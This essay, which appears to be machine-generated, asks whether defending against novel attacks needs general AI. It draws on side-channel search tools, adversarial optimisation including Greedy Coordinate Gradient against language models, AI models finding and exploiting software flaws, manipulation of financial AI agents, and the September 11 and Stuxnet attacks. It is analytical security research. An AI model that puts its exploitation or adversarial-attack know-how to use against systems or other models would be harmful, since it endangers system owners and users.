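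This is a plan for covering unfamiliar attacks with narrow tools, and it has a cost that Abel and colleagues acknowledge. Every additional model brings its own false alarms. With 100 models that each flag 0.1% of harmless orders independently, the share of harmless orders that at least one model flags is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

They therefore suggest moving later to models that predict several properties together, and eventually to more general ones. Experts also haven't agreed which functions should trigger a flag, researchers know little about how the models perform on proteins unlike those in nature, and a short piece of a gene may contain too little information. Wittmann and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that no screening system of this sort was ready for operational use.

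Companies also check the customer's identity, institution and stated research purpose, as *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* (2026) describes. These checks don't depend on the sequence, so they can stop an order even when the design is unrecognisable. But they rely on dangerous customers looking different from legitimate ones, and a researcher with a respectable post who intends harm would be hard to distinguish.

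### When an alarm comes too late

Some losses are irreversible, and for these it matters little how good a detector is if it can report the attack only afterwards. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, develop this point mathematically for financial firms whose AI agents all rely on the same underlying model. They start with one agent and write its expected harm as a product, loosely

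expected harm = chance of a harmful action × severity × how far the harm spreads.

They then consider many agents that share a model. A flaw in that model affects all of them at once, like an attack that reaches every site where a company keeps its records, so adding agents can't reduce system-wide loss below a certain minimum. Separating the agents reduces the spread of harm between them, but lowering that minimum requires either prevention or ending the shared dependence.

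Monitoring doesn't lower the chance that an irreversible event eventually happens, which is the same under every policy for monitoring and intervening while the agents run. If an attacker's total effort is fixed, better detection can even shift more of it towards irreversible actions. Nagaraj and Lee also let attackers and defenders improve over time. Defenders have to keep improving their detection to match the attackers, whereas removing an agent's ability to take a catastrophic action protects against that action whatever the attackers become capable of. For example, an agent without authority to make large, irrevocable transfers cannot make one, however cleverly somebody manipulates it.

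These conclusions depend heavily on the assumptions. The proof that detection cannot help against irreversible harm takes as an axiom that review cannot intercept the irreversible action, which is almost the same as the conclusion. The axiom wouldn't apply to a bank that holds every large transfer for an hour, because the hold makes interception possible. The paper is preliminary, its numbers are illustrative, and the authors say fitting the model to real data is still an open problem. The argument is best read as an account of what follows when review comes too late.

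A general AI system that watches the agents and raises an alarm after the money has gone is no more useful than a narrow one. It could still help by finding dangerous permissions in advance, but that is preventive work. Anyone arguing that defence needs general AI would have to show that this preventive work requires it, and the limits of detection are not evidence of that.

### The four kinds against the three families

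In the table below, "measured" means a test or a real case shows how a defence of that family responded to that kind of novelty. "Argued" means there is reason to expect the result, but the evidence above includes no direct test. "Unknown" means there are reasons to expect different results.

The best measurements mostly don't involve attacks with new mechanisms. Holm's 17% is for new flaws, which don't necessarily involve new mechanisms, and the redesigned toxins would harm people in a known way. ExploitGym tested defences against known kinds of exploit. Although these results are good evidence about what narrow tools miss, they are poor evidence that the tools miss those attacks because they are new.

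| Kind of novelty | Catalogue matching | Anomaly detection | Category-independent constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| New mechanism | Argued: usually misses it, unless its traces resemble those of a recorded attack | Argued: catches it only if it changes behaviour that the detector records | Measured in two cases: KAISER, which separates programs from kernel memory, largely stopped Meltdown but not Spectre |
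| New combination | Argued: may flag a listed step, but has no entry for the sequence | Unknown: the sequence may look odd, or exactly like a fire drill | Argued: stops it if one of the steps needs what the constraint removes |
| New target | Argued: works once somebody connects the target to the tool | Argued: misses it if the target sends no data | Argued: protects only the systems that have the constraint |
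| New scale | Argued: recognises each case but adds no capacity to respond | Argued: notices a surge, perhaps too late | Argued: a rate limit holds unless the attacker controls many accounts or needs only one action |

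## Judging which kinds need general intelligence to invent

An attack can get past every narrow tool and still take no ingenuity to invent. Anybody could think of copying a badge, and a copied badge leaves only one ordinary entry in the door log. Whether narrow tools miss an attack is therefore a poor guide to how much intelligence it took to invent. Much of the appeal of the argument that defence needs general AI comes from the further idea that only general intelligence could invent the attacks nobody has planned for.

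### Inventing, recognising and carrying out

Suppose an electrician cuts the power to the office building for ten minutes and then finds that the side door opens without a badge. The electrician has discovered the reader fault, but if they only report a sticking lock, they haven't recognised it as a way in. Somebody who overhears the report might recognise it, and somebody else might carry out the break-in. Discovering the fault, recognising its use or carrying out the break-in could take general intelligence while the other two take very little.

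Software can divide the work in the same way. Carlini and colleagues describe a flaw that Syzkaller, a fuzzer for the Linux kernel, found in 2024. Syzkaller classified it as a mistake in reading memory, because the checker it relies on reports only the first improper access. The same mistake also changed memory afterwards, which is much more useful to an attacker. Claude Mythos Preview later turned this flaw, by then patched, into an attack that gives an ordinary user full control of a machine. The model was given a list of 100 known kernel flaws and asked to pick out those it might be able to exploit. It chose 40 and succeeded with more than half of them. So the fuzzer found the flaw, and a general model recognised that it could be exploited and carried out the attack. Crediting the whole attack to the model would give a misleading picture of what the invention required.

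### Four questions about an invention

Once the analyst has isolated the inventing, four questions help to judge what it took.

1. Had somebody defined the search space beforehand?
2. Could the searcher check success cheaply?
3. Did the key step join knowledge from different fields?
4. Did the invention depend on predicting how people or institutions would react?

Answering yes to the first two questions and no to the last two suggests that a narrow search is enough. The opposite answers suggest that the invention took general ability.

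The reasoning is mostly about cost. If each attempt costs *c* to make and check, and succeeds with probability *p* independently of the others, the expected cost of a success is

*c*/*p*.

A program can find an attack without understanding anything if it has enough things to try and *c*/*p* is within its owner's budget. A defined search space supplies things to try, and a cheap check keeps *c* low. Understanding raises *p* by improving the guesses. The last two questions are about whether good guesses would require knowledge that a tool built for one job lacks.

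The reader fault gets two yeses and two noes. A tester could list 500 things that might happen to a reader, such as a power cut, a flat battery or a loose cable, and have a machine try one a minute. The machine would finish in a little over eight hours.

The fire-alarm attack is a harder case. Nobody has listed the options, each trial means emptying an occupied building, and the plan depends on predicting that the marshals will leave at the all-clear and that the guard will stop checking badges. But the knowledge all belongs to one trade, building management. The answers are therefore no, no, no and yes. A mixed result like this leaves the matter open, and the analyst should look at which answer makes narrow search difficult.

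A yes to the fourth question matters less when the attacker can test people's reactions. A fraudster can send a thousand versions of an email to a million people and keep the version that gets the most replies, without having to predict which one that will be. The intruder can't test this way, because he gets only one try before the manager becomes suspicious.

### Narrow systems that found new attacks

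Fuzzers do almost perfectly on the first two questions, since any string of bytes is a possible input and a crash is easy to detect. But a fuzzer that looks for crashes can find only bugs that cause them, so most of its findings are new instances of old types of mistake.

Automated searches for processor side channels have produced something newer. *Osiris* (Weber, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2021) starts from the observation that known timing channels share three steps. One instruction puts part of the processor into a known state. A second may then change that state, depending on a secret, and the time a third takes shows whether the state changed. The paper's program blindly combines instructions from a machine-readable list and times the third instruction with and without the second. A large difference makes the combination a candidate side channel.

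Osiris ran for more than 500 hours on five Intel and AMD processors, rediscovering known channels and finding four new ones. One new channel used the instruction that supplies random numbers. Weber and colleagues used it to send 95.2 bits a second between virtual machines on Amazon's cloud, without relying on the memory system that earlier channels had mostly exploited. They also showed that their new channels undermine several proposed secure cache designs. A defender who had planned for timing channels by securing the cache would therefore have prepared the wrong defense, which is good evidence that the mechanism was new at that level of detail.

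Osiris could search only the space its developers had defined. Weber and colleagues list twelve known channels, and Osiris could find five of them. The other seven need several instructions in a row, particular data, or two programs running at once.

Revizor, another tool from 2021, tests a processor against a written statement of what it is allowed to leak. Oleksenko, Fetzer and colleagues (2021), in *Revizor*, call this statement a contract. Let P be a program, D and D′ two sets of data, and C the processor's starting state. The processor keeps the contract if, in every case,

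Contract(P, D) = Contract(P, D′) implies Trace(P, D, C) = Trace(P, D′, C),

where the trace is what an attacker can observe, for example by timing the cache. In other words, two runs that the contract treats as indistinguishable should also look the same to the attacker. Revizor generates random programs and data until it finds a pair that breaks the rule. It doesn't need to know how the processor works inside.

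Oleksenko and colleagues first gave Revizor a contract under which speculation leaks nothing, and it found a form of Spectre within a few minutes. They then changed the contract to permit that leak, and Revizor found another. After they permitted both, it found a minor variant that nobody had described. On an ordinary desktop computer, Revizor took under two hours on average to find each of four known attacks that people had missed for years. The search was fast because *p* is much higher than the enormous number of possible programs would suggest. A leak shows up in many programs, and the search needs to find only one of them.

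Later work has moved from rediscovering known leaks to finding new ones. In *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak*, Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues (2025) extended Revizor to test the boundaries between virtual machines, the kernel and ordinary programs. They described the known leaks to the tool so that it would report only unexpected ones. In 88 machine-days of testing on six processors, it found four new leaks and raised two false alarms.

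AMD assigned CVE numbers to four flaws as a result. AMD's *Technical Guidance for Mitigating Transient Scheduler Attacks* (2025) calls them "new speculative side channel attacks" and tells customers to install new processor microcode and system software updates. By contrast, when a researcher reported a different timing effect in AMD's schedulers, the company judged it a variant of known techniques and said its existing advice still applied. AMD's distinction is close to the test of whether the planned response would have worked. By that test, the 2025 leaks involve a new mechanism. The Hacker News has since reported another flaw of the same kind, with a 2026 CVE number.

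Neither Osiris nor Revizor uses a language model. Both generate programs at random within limits that people set, so they are about as narrow as tools for inventing attacks can be.

Optimisation has produced new attacks on AI systems too. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that tiny, calculated changes to a picture could make an image-recognition network misidentify it, even though people saw no difference. In a common form of the calculation, the attacker starts with a picture *x* whose correct label is *y*, and looks for the change δ that maximises

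loss(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where *f* is the network, the loss measures how wrong its answer is, and ε limits the size of the change. The network's own mathematics indicates which way to adjust each pixel, so the search hardly has to guess. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, published a decade later, applies a similar method to the text that people give language models. The answers to the four questions are again yes, yes, no and no.

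Drug and protein design software is a less clear case. It searches a defined space of molecules or amino-acid chains for ones with desirable predicted properties. The user chooses the properties, so in principle the same search could look for harmful ones. But the quick check only predicts whether a design will work, and somebody has to make and test the design to find out. The answer to the second question is therefore yes only if the goal is a design that a program predicts will work.

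### What people contributed to these searches

In all of these cases, a person decided what to search and what would count as success.

| Search | What people supplied | What the software supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Osiris | The three-step pattern, the timing test and the uses for what it found | Four new combinations of instructions |
| Revizor in 2025 | A description of known leaks, templates for crossing each boundary, and analysis of the results | Random programs that leaked unexpectedly |
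| Greedy Coordinate Gradient | The goal and the measure of progress | The string of characters |
| Paraphrase Project | The idea that redesigned toxins might get past a tool that compares sequences | The redesigned sequences |

People may also have done more with the results than the table shows. Slashdot's *AMD Warns of New Meltdown, Spectre-like Bugs Affecting CPUs*, quoting The Register, reports that AMD said it discovered the four flaws while investigating Microsoft's report. On that account, AMD's engineers found the flaws by following up on Revizor's output.

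A sceptic could argue, with good reason, that the real inventors were the people who framed the searches, and that they used general intelligence to do it. Before 2018, processor designers assumed that discarded work leaked nothing, which is roughly the assumption in Revizor's strictest contract, and researchers had known how to time the cache since about 2005. Somebody could in principle have built a simple version of Revizor years before Spectre, but they would first have had to doubt an assumption that almost everyone shared, which is not something a fuzzer does.

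However, nobody could have predicted from the templates that framed the 2025 tests which four leaks would turn up. Someone who has framed a search can also run it again on next year's processors without needing a new idea.

The sceptic's point also supports general AI less than it might seem to. If a person with a narrow tool can invent a new mechanism, human attackers and defenders can already do so. Whether either side needs a machine with general intelligence depends on whether people can frame searches quickly enough.

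### General models as inventors

People have had to do less of the framing with language models. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (Happe, 2025) describes how security researcher Sean Heelan used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel in 2025. He selected the relevant code, explained what it did, described the threat and told the model to look for use-after-free errors. The model identified the flaw in 8 of 100 runs.

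A year later, Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview what was essentially a one-sentence request to find a vulnerability in a program. Anthropic says the model found nearly all of the flaws "without any human steering", but that describes its work after the request. The researchers had also chosen the programs, told each copy of the model which file to focus on and supplied a checker that reliably distinguishes real memory errors from imagined ones. The model itself ranked the files by how likely they were to contain something interesting.

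Carlini and colleagues say they did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for security work, and that its skill "emerged" from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. This is a company's account of its own training, so outsiders can't easily check it. If it is accurate, general training is enough to produce an expert attacker. The skill may still depend on specialised knowledge, because Carlini and colleagues also credit language models with an "encyclopedic knowledge of prior bugs".

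They illustrate the improvement with Firefox. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, had found flaws in the browser's JavaScript engine but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the experiment was repeated with Mythos Preview, it did so 181 times and gained partial control another 29 times. The test environment left out the browser's sandbox, so none of these exploits alone could have taken over a real user's computer. Because the flaws were already known, the comparison measures how well the models carry out an attack and provides almost no evidence about their ability to invent one.

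The FFmpeg flaw is a better test of invention. When FFmpeg decodes a video, it numbers each section of a frame and reserves one number for spots that belong to no section. A specially made frame could have so many sections that one received the reserved number. The decoder would then treat a spot outside the frame as part of the picture and write to memory it shouldn't. The flaw isn't critical, and Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to exploit, but every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed it for 16 years.

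The four questions are misleading here. The code was available, a crash is easy to detect, anyone who writes video software would know the relevant facts, and the attack doesn't depend on how anyone reacts. A narrow search should therefore be enough, but fuzzers had missed the flaw in one of the most thoroughly tested programs in the world, probably because *p* was tiny. Ordinary videos have only a handful of sections per frame. Suppose a fuzzer tries 1,000 files a second for 16 years, or about 500 billion files, and one file in 10¹⁵ has the necessary structure. Its chance of finding the flaw is about 0.05%. Mythos Preview could read the code, notice that the section numbers might run out, and build the right file on purpose.

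Random search is only one kind of narrow search, though. The decoder copied numbers from a large counter into smaller spaces, and compilers can warn about that. Old programs tend to produce many such warnings, nearly all harmless, so the hard part may have been recognising the one that mattered. In a comment under Schneier's *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster at Finding and Exploiting Zero-Days* (2026), Clive Robinson argues that finding new instances of known classes of flaw takes only a database and rules, not reasoning. If he is right, a rule-based tool should be able to find flaws like this one for about $10,000, the cost of the model's FFmpeg runs.

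Rules are less likely to be enough for *logic flaws*, in which a program does what its code says but not what its owner intended. A login page that lets a stranger in doesn't crash or do anything else that a fuzzer could recognise as wrong. To see the problem, the searcher has to know what a login page is for. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found many such flaws, including several that gave strangers an administrator's powers. They concede that they have no near-perfect check for this type, as they do for others, and they withheld the details because the flaws were unpatched. Of all the evidence about Mythos Preview, this points most directly to something broader than narrow search, but it is also the hardest to verify.

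### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge tested systems that combine language models with conventional tools. *SoK* (2026), a study of the contest, describes how teams had to build systems that find and patch flaws in real C and Java programs without human help. The organisers planted 70 flaws for the final in August 2025. The seven systems together found 54 of these and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, according to the same presentation.

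The systems spent $359,000 on computing, of which $82,000, or about 23%, went on language models. Spending is a rough measure of how much each part contributed, but it suggests that the conventional parts mattered. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) reports that the teams disagreed over whether AI should replace traditional tools or supplement them.

The contest is weak evidence about invention, because the organisers mostly tested for known types of flaw. NYU's *Alum-run cybersecurity company Trail of Bits wins big* notes that one system, Buttercup, proved the existence of flaws of 20 of the 25 types that CWE ranks as most dangerous. The systems had not seen the planted flaws before, but a defender could have listed every type beforehand.

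### Whether a general model has found a new kind of attack

Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview used well-understood techniques, and that the particular flaws and the way the model chained them were new. They add that most people who find and exploit flaws also reuse known types. Mozilla also reported that the model had found no entirely new classes of flaw.

A discovery from June 2026 comes closer to something new. *Codex Discovered a Hidden HTTP/2 Bomb* (Luong, Phan and Lam, 2026) describes an attack that can disable most major web servers in their default settings, and credits the discovery to Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The attack combines a compression bomb, a small message that takes up a lot of memory when the server unpacks it, with a method of holding a connection open so that the server can't free the memory. People had known both techniques for a decade. Someone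 at Calif, the security company that published the attack, had missed it when reviewing the relevant part of the HTTP/2 design years earlier. Calif estimates that more than 880,000 websites may be exposed, according to SecurityWeek's *‘HTTP/2 Bomb’ Exploit Knocks Web Servers Offline in Seconds*.

The attack probably qualifies as a new combination, but it isn't a new mechanism. The two steps together do more than either does alone. Each seems tolerable on its own, because a server can cope with a large message that it soon discards or with a slow connection that uses little memory. These reasons are reconstructions. Both steps fall within the same specialty.

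It is also unclear how much of the idea was Codex's. Luong and colleagues write that Codex discovered the attack, while SecurityWeek writes that the researchers discovered it using Codex. The difference matters a lot because the researchers may have framed the problem. If they asked Codex to look for ways to combine old techniques, they supplied half the invention.

When Happe reviewed abuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in mid-2025, attackers were using language models to speed up their work but hadn't created new methods with them. Google reported in 2026 that criminals had used a model to find an unknown flaw in a popular web administration tool and get past its two-factor login, according to *Cybersecurity Alarms Grow Louder*. This shows that criminals can now get zero-days from models, but not that the type of flaw was new.

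These cases don't rule out the possibility that a general model has found a new class of attack that nobody has published. People who find unpatched flaws often withhold the details, and an attacker with a new class of attack would have strong reason to keep it secret.

### From "invented by" to "needed"

If a general model invents an attack, general intelligence was enough to invent it. To conclude that it was *needed*, somebody has to show that narrower methods with similar resources would have failed.

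Spectre shows how badly the inference can go wrong. Very able people discovered it, and their discovery seemed to depend on broad understanding, but Revizor can find it in minutes using random programs and a simple rule. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Revizor's developers already knew about Spectre. The leaks from 2025 are a better test because nobody knew about them beforehand.

The HTTP/2 attack could be similar. A catalogue of 200 techniques contains 19,900 pairs, and a program that tried one pair a minute against a test server would test them all in under two weeks. The program would need a working version of every technique and a way to join any two of them, which may be the difficult part. Exhaustive search is impractical for chains of five techniques, so an inventor needs some way to tell promising chains from the rest.

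FFmpeg offers the best support for the inference, because people had actually tried narrow methods on it for years. But people had also reviewed the code, and a lack of general intelligence can't explain why they failed. Carlini and colleagues think a large part of the model's advantage is thoroughness, since it can examine every important file, including those a person would skip, assuming somebody had already checked them. A specialised system might be that thorough as easily as a general one.

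The label "general-purpose" also causes confusion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) observes that leading AI systems do well on some expert-level tasks but struggle with simpler ones, such as counting the objects in a picture. A general-purpose model may therefore find a flaw using only its deep knowledge of code. It is not clear that finding any of the published flaws required cross-domain general intelligence, the ability in dispute.

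The opposite inference is no safer. "A narrow tool found it, so nobody needed general intelligence" leaves out the person who framed the search.

### The four kinds in turn

There is good evidence that a narrow search can find new mechanisms once somebody has defined what to search. Osiris and Revizor found theirs by trying random programs, but both were looking for side channels, a broad type that people already knew existed. It is harder to imagine such a search producing the computer that the FORCEDENTRY exploit built from an image format's drawing commands, because nobody had defined a search space that contained it. Inventing a mechanism that nobody knows how to search for may well take general intelligence, whether a person's or a machine's.

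General models have their strongest record in finding new combinations within one field. They found the OpenBSD flaw, the chains of Linux vulnerabilities and probably the HTTP/2 attack. These successes show that general models are useful for this work, but not that they are necessary. Cross-field combinations are the natural place to look for attacks that only general intelligence could invent, since the answer to the third question is yes for them by definition. None of the AI discoveries above is clearly a cross-field combination, so they are not evidence for or against the claim that such combinations require general intelligence.

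Finding a new target is much easier than judging what an attack on it would achieve. A scanner can list every device in the office building that accepts a badge, including the ventilation panel, without any understanding. Predicting that turning off the air on a hot afternoon would empty the offices takes some idea of how people behave. When the attacker wants money, a narrow program may be able to estimate a target's value from prices or company accounts. An attacker who wants publicity, like the groups that Crenshaw and Dolnik studied, has to predict what journalists and governments will do, and has few chances to practise. The evidence comes from human attackers, so it can't show whether a narrow system could have chosen the same targets.

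New scale takes the least invention. Morris's worm overwhelmed its victims because he misjudged how often it should copy itself, a mistake that didn't require general intelligence. But carrying out an attack at scale can require it. If a thousand buildings all have different locks, an attacker needs either a thousand experts or software that can adapt to each building, and general models are making such software easier to get.

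### From "needed to invent" to "needed to defend"

Even if an attack took general intelligence to invent, stopping it may not, because the inventor has to find a complete route that works, while the defender only has to remove one thing the route depends on. KAISER, which was built to stop a different attack, largely stopped Meltdown. A limit on how much memory one connection can hold ought to weaken the HTTP/2 attack even if the server recognises neither technique, although an attacker with many connections could get around it.

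Repairs can also be much simpler than discoveries. DARPA reports that systems in the AI Cyber Challenge submitted patches in an average of 45 minutes, and that four of the seven teams produced single-line patches. These patches fixed known types of flaw, so a repair for a new mechanism could take far longer. AMD's repair for the scheduler leaks required changes to both its processors' microcode and the software that runs on them.

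Carlini and colleagues think models may weaken defences that mainly make an attack tedious, but they expect hard barriers to remain important. One of their examples is a rule that no region of memory can be both writable and executable. Enforcing the rule takes no intelligence, and it prevents an attacker from writing new code into a region and running it there.

There are some good objections. If the loss is irreversible, a defender who learns of an attack only by suffering it has learned too late, and finding the attack first may require the same abilities the attacker needed. Somebody also has to understand how the system's parts depend on one another to decide where the barriers go. Both tasks happen before the attack, when people have time and can use general models to help. Carlini and colleagues, for example, say they might have dismissed the FreeBSD flaw as impossible to exploit if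 the model hadn't exploited it. Defenders would be worse off without such help, but this shows only that general AI is useful to them, not that they need it.

The inference is most plausible for an attacker who predicts the defender's reactions and adapts to them during the attack. Suppose somebody phones reception, claims to be the building's owner, and changes the story each time the receptionist hesitates. No list of suspicious stories will cover every version, and a receptionist who tries to outguess the caller may be fooled. The usual protection is a rule that the receptionist hangs up and calls the owner back on a number already on file. This works against any story and needs no insight into the caller. But the receptionist has to follow the rule, and a persuasive enough caller may talk them out of it.

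## Three attacks taken through the whole procedure

Assessing a real attack usually requires all the tests together. The September 11 attacks, the Stuxnet worm and a login bypass that Google reported in May 2026 all look new in more than one way. For each, an assessor can choose the catalogue and its date, fill in the novelty profile, work out what the defences measured and missed, judge what the invention required, and then look for where a careful second assessor could disagree.

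### The September 11 attacks

On September 11, 2001, nineteen al-Qaeda members hijacked four American airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in a field in Pennsylvania. Nearly 3,000 people died.

The US government had no single catalogue of possible attacks. *Foresight-and Hindsight*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's official 2004 report, describes what people in different parts of the government had considered beforehand.

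| Who | What they had considered | What they had prepared |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | A 1999 paper named "suicide hijacking" as one of a few main scenarios and judged it unlikely | No defence against it in particular |
| NORAD, which defends North American airspace | Aircraft used as weapons, arriving from overseas | Exercises that assumed there would be time to send interceptors |
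| Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator | A 1998 exercise in which terrorists flew a stolen jet full of explosives at Washington | No clear solution, because nobody had a way to get the president's orders in time |
| The CIA's Counterterrorist Center | No analysis of aircraft as weapons | Nothing |

There were scattered warnings too. In 1995 a man involved in a plot to bomb airliners told the Philippine authorities that he and an accomplice had discussed flying a plane into CIA headquarters. In 1998 intelligence agencies heard that a group of Libyans hoped to crash a plane into the World Trade Center, but couldn't corroborate the report. Somebody planning a NORAD exercise suggested a scenario in which a hijacked airliner hit the Pentagon. The planners dropped the idea as unrealistic and a distraction from the exercise's main subject, a war in Korea.

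The FAA's catalogue is the most useful choice because the FAA regulated airlines and airport checkpoints, and the right date for it is September 10, 2001. Suicide hijacking doesn't count as an entry, because the FAA had written it down but hadn't planned for it.

The mechanisms were old. Hijackers had been taking over airliners for decades, and al-Qaeda had already carried out suicide attacks with trucks and a boat. The targets were also familiar to the government. Terrorists had bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, and a 1995 intelligence estimate listed Wall Street, the White House, the Capitol and civil aviation as vulnerable.

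The combination was new relative to the FAA's defences. Airlines had trained their crews for hijackers who had demands, and that training did not suit hijackers who meant to die. Unusually, the reason for tolerating this risk is on record. The FAA's analysts judged a suicide hijacking unlikely because it offered no "opportunity for dialogue" through which al-Qaeda could free its prisoners. They had considered the combination but dismissed it because they made the same assumption about hijackers' aims that left the crews unprepared.

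Four hijackings in one morning suggest a new scale as well, but the test requires that the planned response would have worked against a smaller attack. In Clarke's exercise, officials couldn't say how they would stop even one plane. The number of deaths doesn't settle the matter, because a novelty profile doesn't measure harm. (A week before the attacks, Clarke asked a superior to imagine the day after an attack that had killed "hundreds" of Americans.)

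### "Failure of imagination"

The 9/11 Commission describes the possibility of a suicide hijacking as "imaginable, and imagined". People often sum up the government's mistake as a "failure of imagination", which is wrong if it means that nobody had thought of the attack. The Commission does list imagination first among four kinds of failure, followed by policy, capabilities and management.

The Commission mostly criticizes what officials did next. After Pearl Harbor, the intelligence agencies developed methods for avoiding surprise attacks, and the Commission summarizes these methods in four steps.

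1. Think about how an enemy might launch a surprise attack.
2. Identify signs that would point to the most dangerous possibilities.
3. Collect intelligence on those signs where feasible.
4. Adopt defences against the most dangerous possibilities, or at least arrange an earlier warning.

Several people had taken the first step for aircraft, but the Commission found little evidence that anyone had regularly applied the whole method to al-Qaeda, except for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. It concludes that the methods "were not really tried", rather than that they failed. It believes that an analysis from the attackers' side would soon have identified their main difficulty, finding somebody willing to die who could fly a large jet. Terrorists taking flying lessons would then have been an obvious sign to look for. In July 2001 an FBI report described possible terrorists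 training in Arizona, and in August the FBI arrested Zacarias Moussaoui after he behaved suspiciously at a flight school in Minnesota. The director of the CIA received a briefing headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". None of this affected the government's warnings, because nobody had asked the agencies to watch for it.

More brainstorming might help with unknown attacks, but when an attack was known and nobody acted on it, somebody has to take responsibility for turning the scenario into a defence.

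One could reasonably object that a scenario buried among thousands of others hardly counts as knowledge. Clarke testified that a warning about suicide hijacking would have been one more speculative theory among tens or hundreds of thousands of warnings about terrorism. This is a good excuse for someone who had to read all the warnings, but a weaker one for the FAA, whose paper named only a few main scenarios. The FAA could have examined each without predicting which would happen.

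### What the aviation defences missed

Checkpoint screeners looked for weapons and bombs, NORAD looked for aircraft arriving from abroad, and crews expected hijackers to make demands. None of these defences were checks on what the hijackers intended to do with the plane. A hardened cockpit door would have made the hijackings much harder whatever the hijackers intended, though a better system for predicting intentions might also have helped. The Commission lists the door, air marshals on domestic flights and different crew training among the changes that a serious study of suicide hijacking could have suggested. A strong door would not stop a pilot from deliberately crashing the plane, which was the most plausible explanation for the loss of EgyptAir Flight 990 in 1999.

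On the four questions about invention, the attack looks like a product of general intelligence. Nobody had defined a search space, the attackers couldn't easily test the plan, and it depended on predicting how crews would behave. It is less clear whether the plan joined different fields. A counterterrorism specialist would have known about both hijackings and suicide bombings, though carrying out the attack also took trained pilots. But the idea didn't require unusual ingenuity. Clarke attributed his awareness of the danger more to Tom Clancy's novels than to intelligence warnings, and a Justice Department lawyer had already considered the legal problems of shooting down an airliner, apparently on his own initiative.

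A second assessor might count the FAA's paper as a catalogue entry, which would make the combination already known, and might record new scale instead because of the attack's speed. Passengers on the fourth plane learned of the other crashes by phone and fought the hijackers about 70 minutes after the first crash. If al-Qaeda had attacked once a month, the second crew would have known not to cooperate. On a stricter reading, no scale was new, because the passengers improvised this response and nobody had planned it. Both assessors could agree on all the facts and still fill in the profile differently.

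### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a worm that sabotaged centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at the Iranian plant in Natanz. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) describes two versions. The earlier one, which existed by 2007, interfered with the system that protected the centrifuges from excess pressure. The later one, from 2009, changed the centrifuges' speed.

The relevant catalogue is the one the plant's security staff had in 2007. Iran hasn't published it, so an assessor has to infer it from how the plant worked. Langner divides the attack into three layers, and each needs its own entry in the profile.

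| Layer | Property the attack exploited | New to the plant? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary computers | In the later version, undiscovered flaws in Windows and trust in stolen certificates, which made the worm look like a legitimate company's software | The individual flaws were new |
| Industrial controllers, the small computers that run machinery | They ran whatever code the engineering software loaded, and operators relied on what they reported | Probably new as a way to attack, though a normal feature of the product |
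| Centrifuges | Their rotors broke under stress | No, the plant's engineers had struggled with this for years |

The middle row is the hardest to classify. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) lists the first rootkit for industrial controllers among the worm's components. Rootkits, which hide malicious code from the people who run a machine, were already common on ordinary computers. But antivirus software, the usual response to a rootkit, ran on ordinary computers and would not have worked on a controller. By that check, the mechanism was new at the level of detail that mattered for defence.

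The combination was also new. Iran accepted constant breakages partly because it could make centrifuges faster than they broke and the protection system kept the rest running. Presumably, it also trusted the controllers because they were isolated from the internet, and contractors' laptops because an infected laptop doesn't normally damage machinery. Stuxnet made all these reasons false. Contractors unknowingly carried it to the isolated controllers, which it altered, and its earlier version used the protection system to damage the centrifuges.

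The plant was not a new target, since saboteurs had previously supplied Iran's nuclear programme with tampered equipment. The scale was not new either. Stuxnet infected roughly 100,000 computers worldwide, but this did not overwhelm anyone's capacity to respond, and Langner thinks the attackers limited the damage so that it would look like the result of unreliable equipment. The extent of the damage is uncertain because outsiders don't know how many controllers were infected.

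### What Stuxnet got past

In 2007 somebody submitted a sample of the early version to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs. It looked much like an ordinary project file for Siemens controllers, and no antivirus company understood what it was. The later version had zero-days and stolen certificates, which Langner argues made it easier to recognise as malicious, because ordinary engineering files don't have them.

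The operators' screens showed data from the controllers, and during an attack the early version of the worm replayed readings it had already recorded. An anomaly detector that used those readings would have detected nothing unusual. A gauge that the controllers could neither read nor adjust would have shown the true pressure, even if nobody in the plant had heard of the worm.

A narrow tool could also have used other data. In the laboratory, Langner's team found that an infected monitoring computer contacted the controllers every few seconds, a pattern that specialists could not miss. He says that a thorough analysis of this traffic at Natanz would have revealed the problem within hours. However, he isn't certain that the plant used the monitoring software involved, and his team already knew that something was wrong. He adds that staff might have heard scores of centrifuges slowing down and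 speeding up again if they had taken off their ear protection.

### One mind or a team

Symantec, which did much of the early analysis of Stuxnet, made the most direct estimate of the size of the team that built it. Its *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2010) puts the core team at five to ten people working for six months, and notes that the code required experts in several fields. The estimate leaves out managers, testers and the people who ran the supporting servers. It is probably low, because Symantec's oldest sample at the time dated from June 2009 and analysts had not yet identified the 2007 version.

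Symantec's investigation also shows that one kind of expertise wasn't enough. Its analysts had decoded all the instructions meant for the controllers but couldn't tell whether a given instruction affected a pump, a centrifuge or a conveyor belt. They published an appeal for someone with experience programming controllers in several industries.

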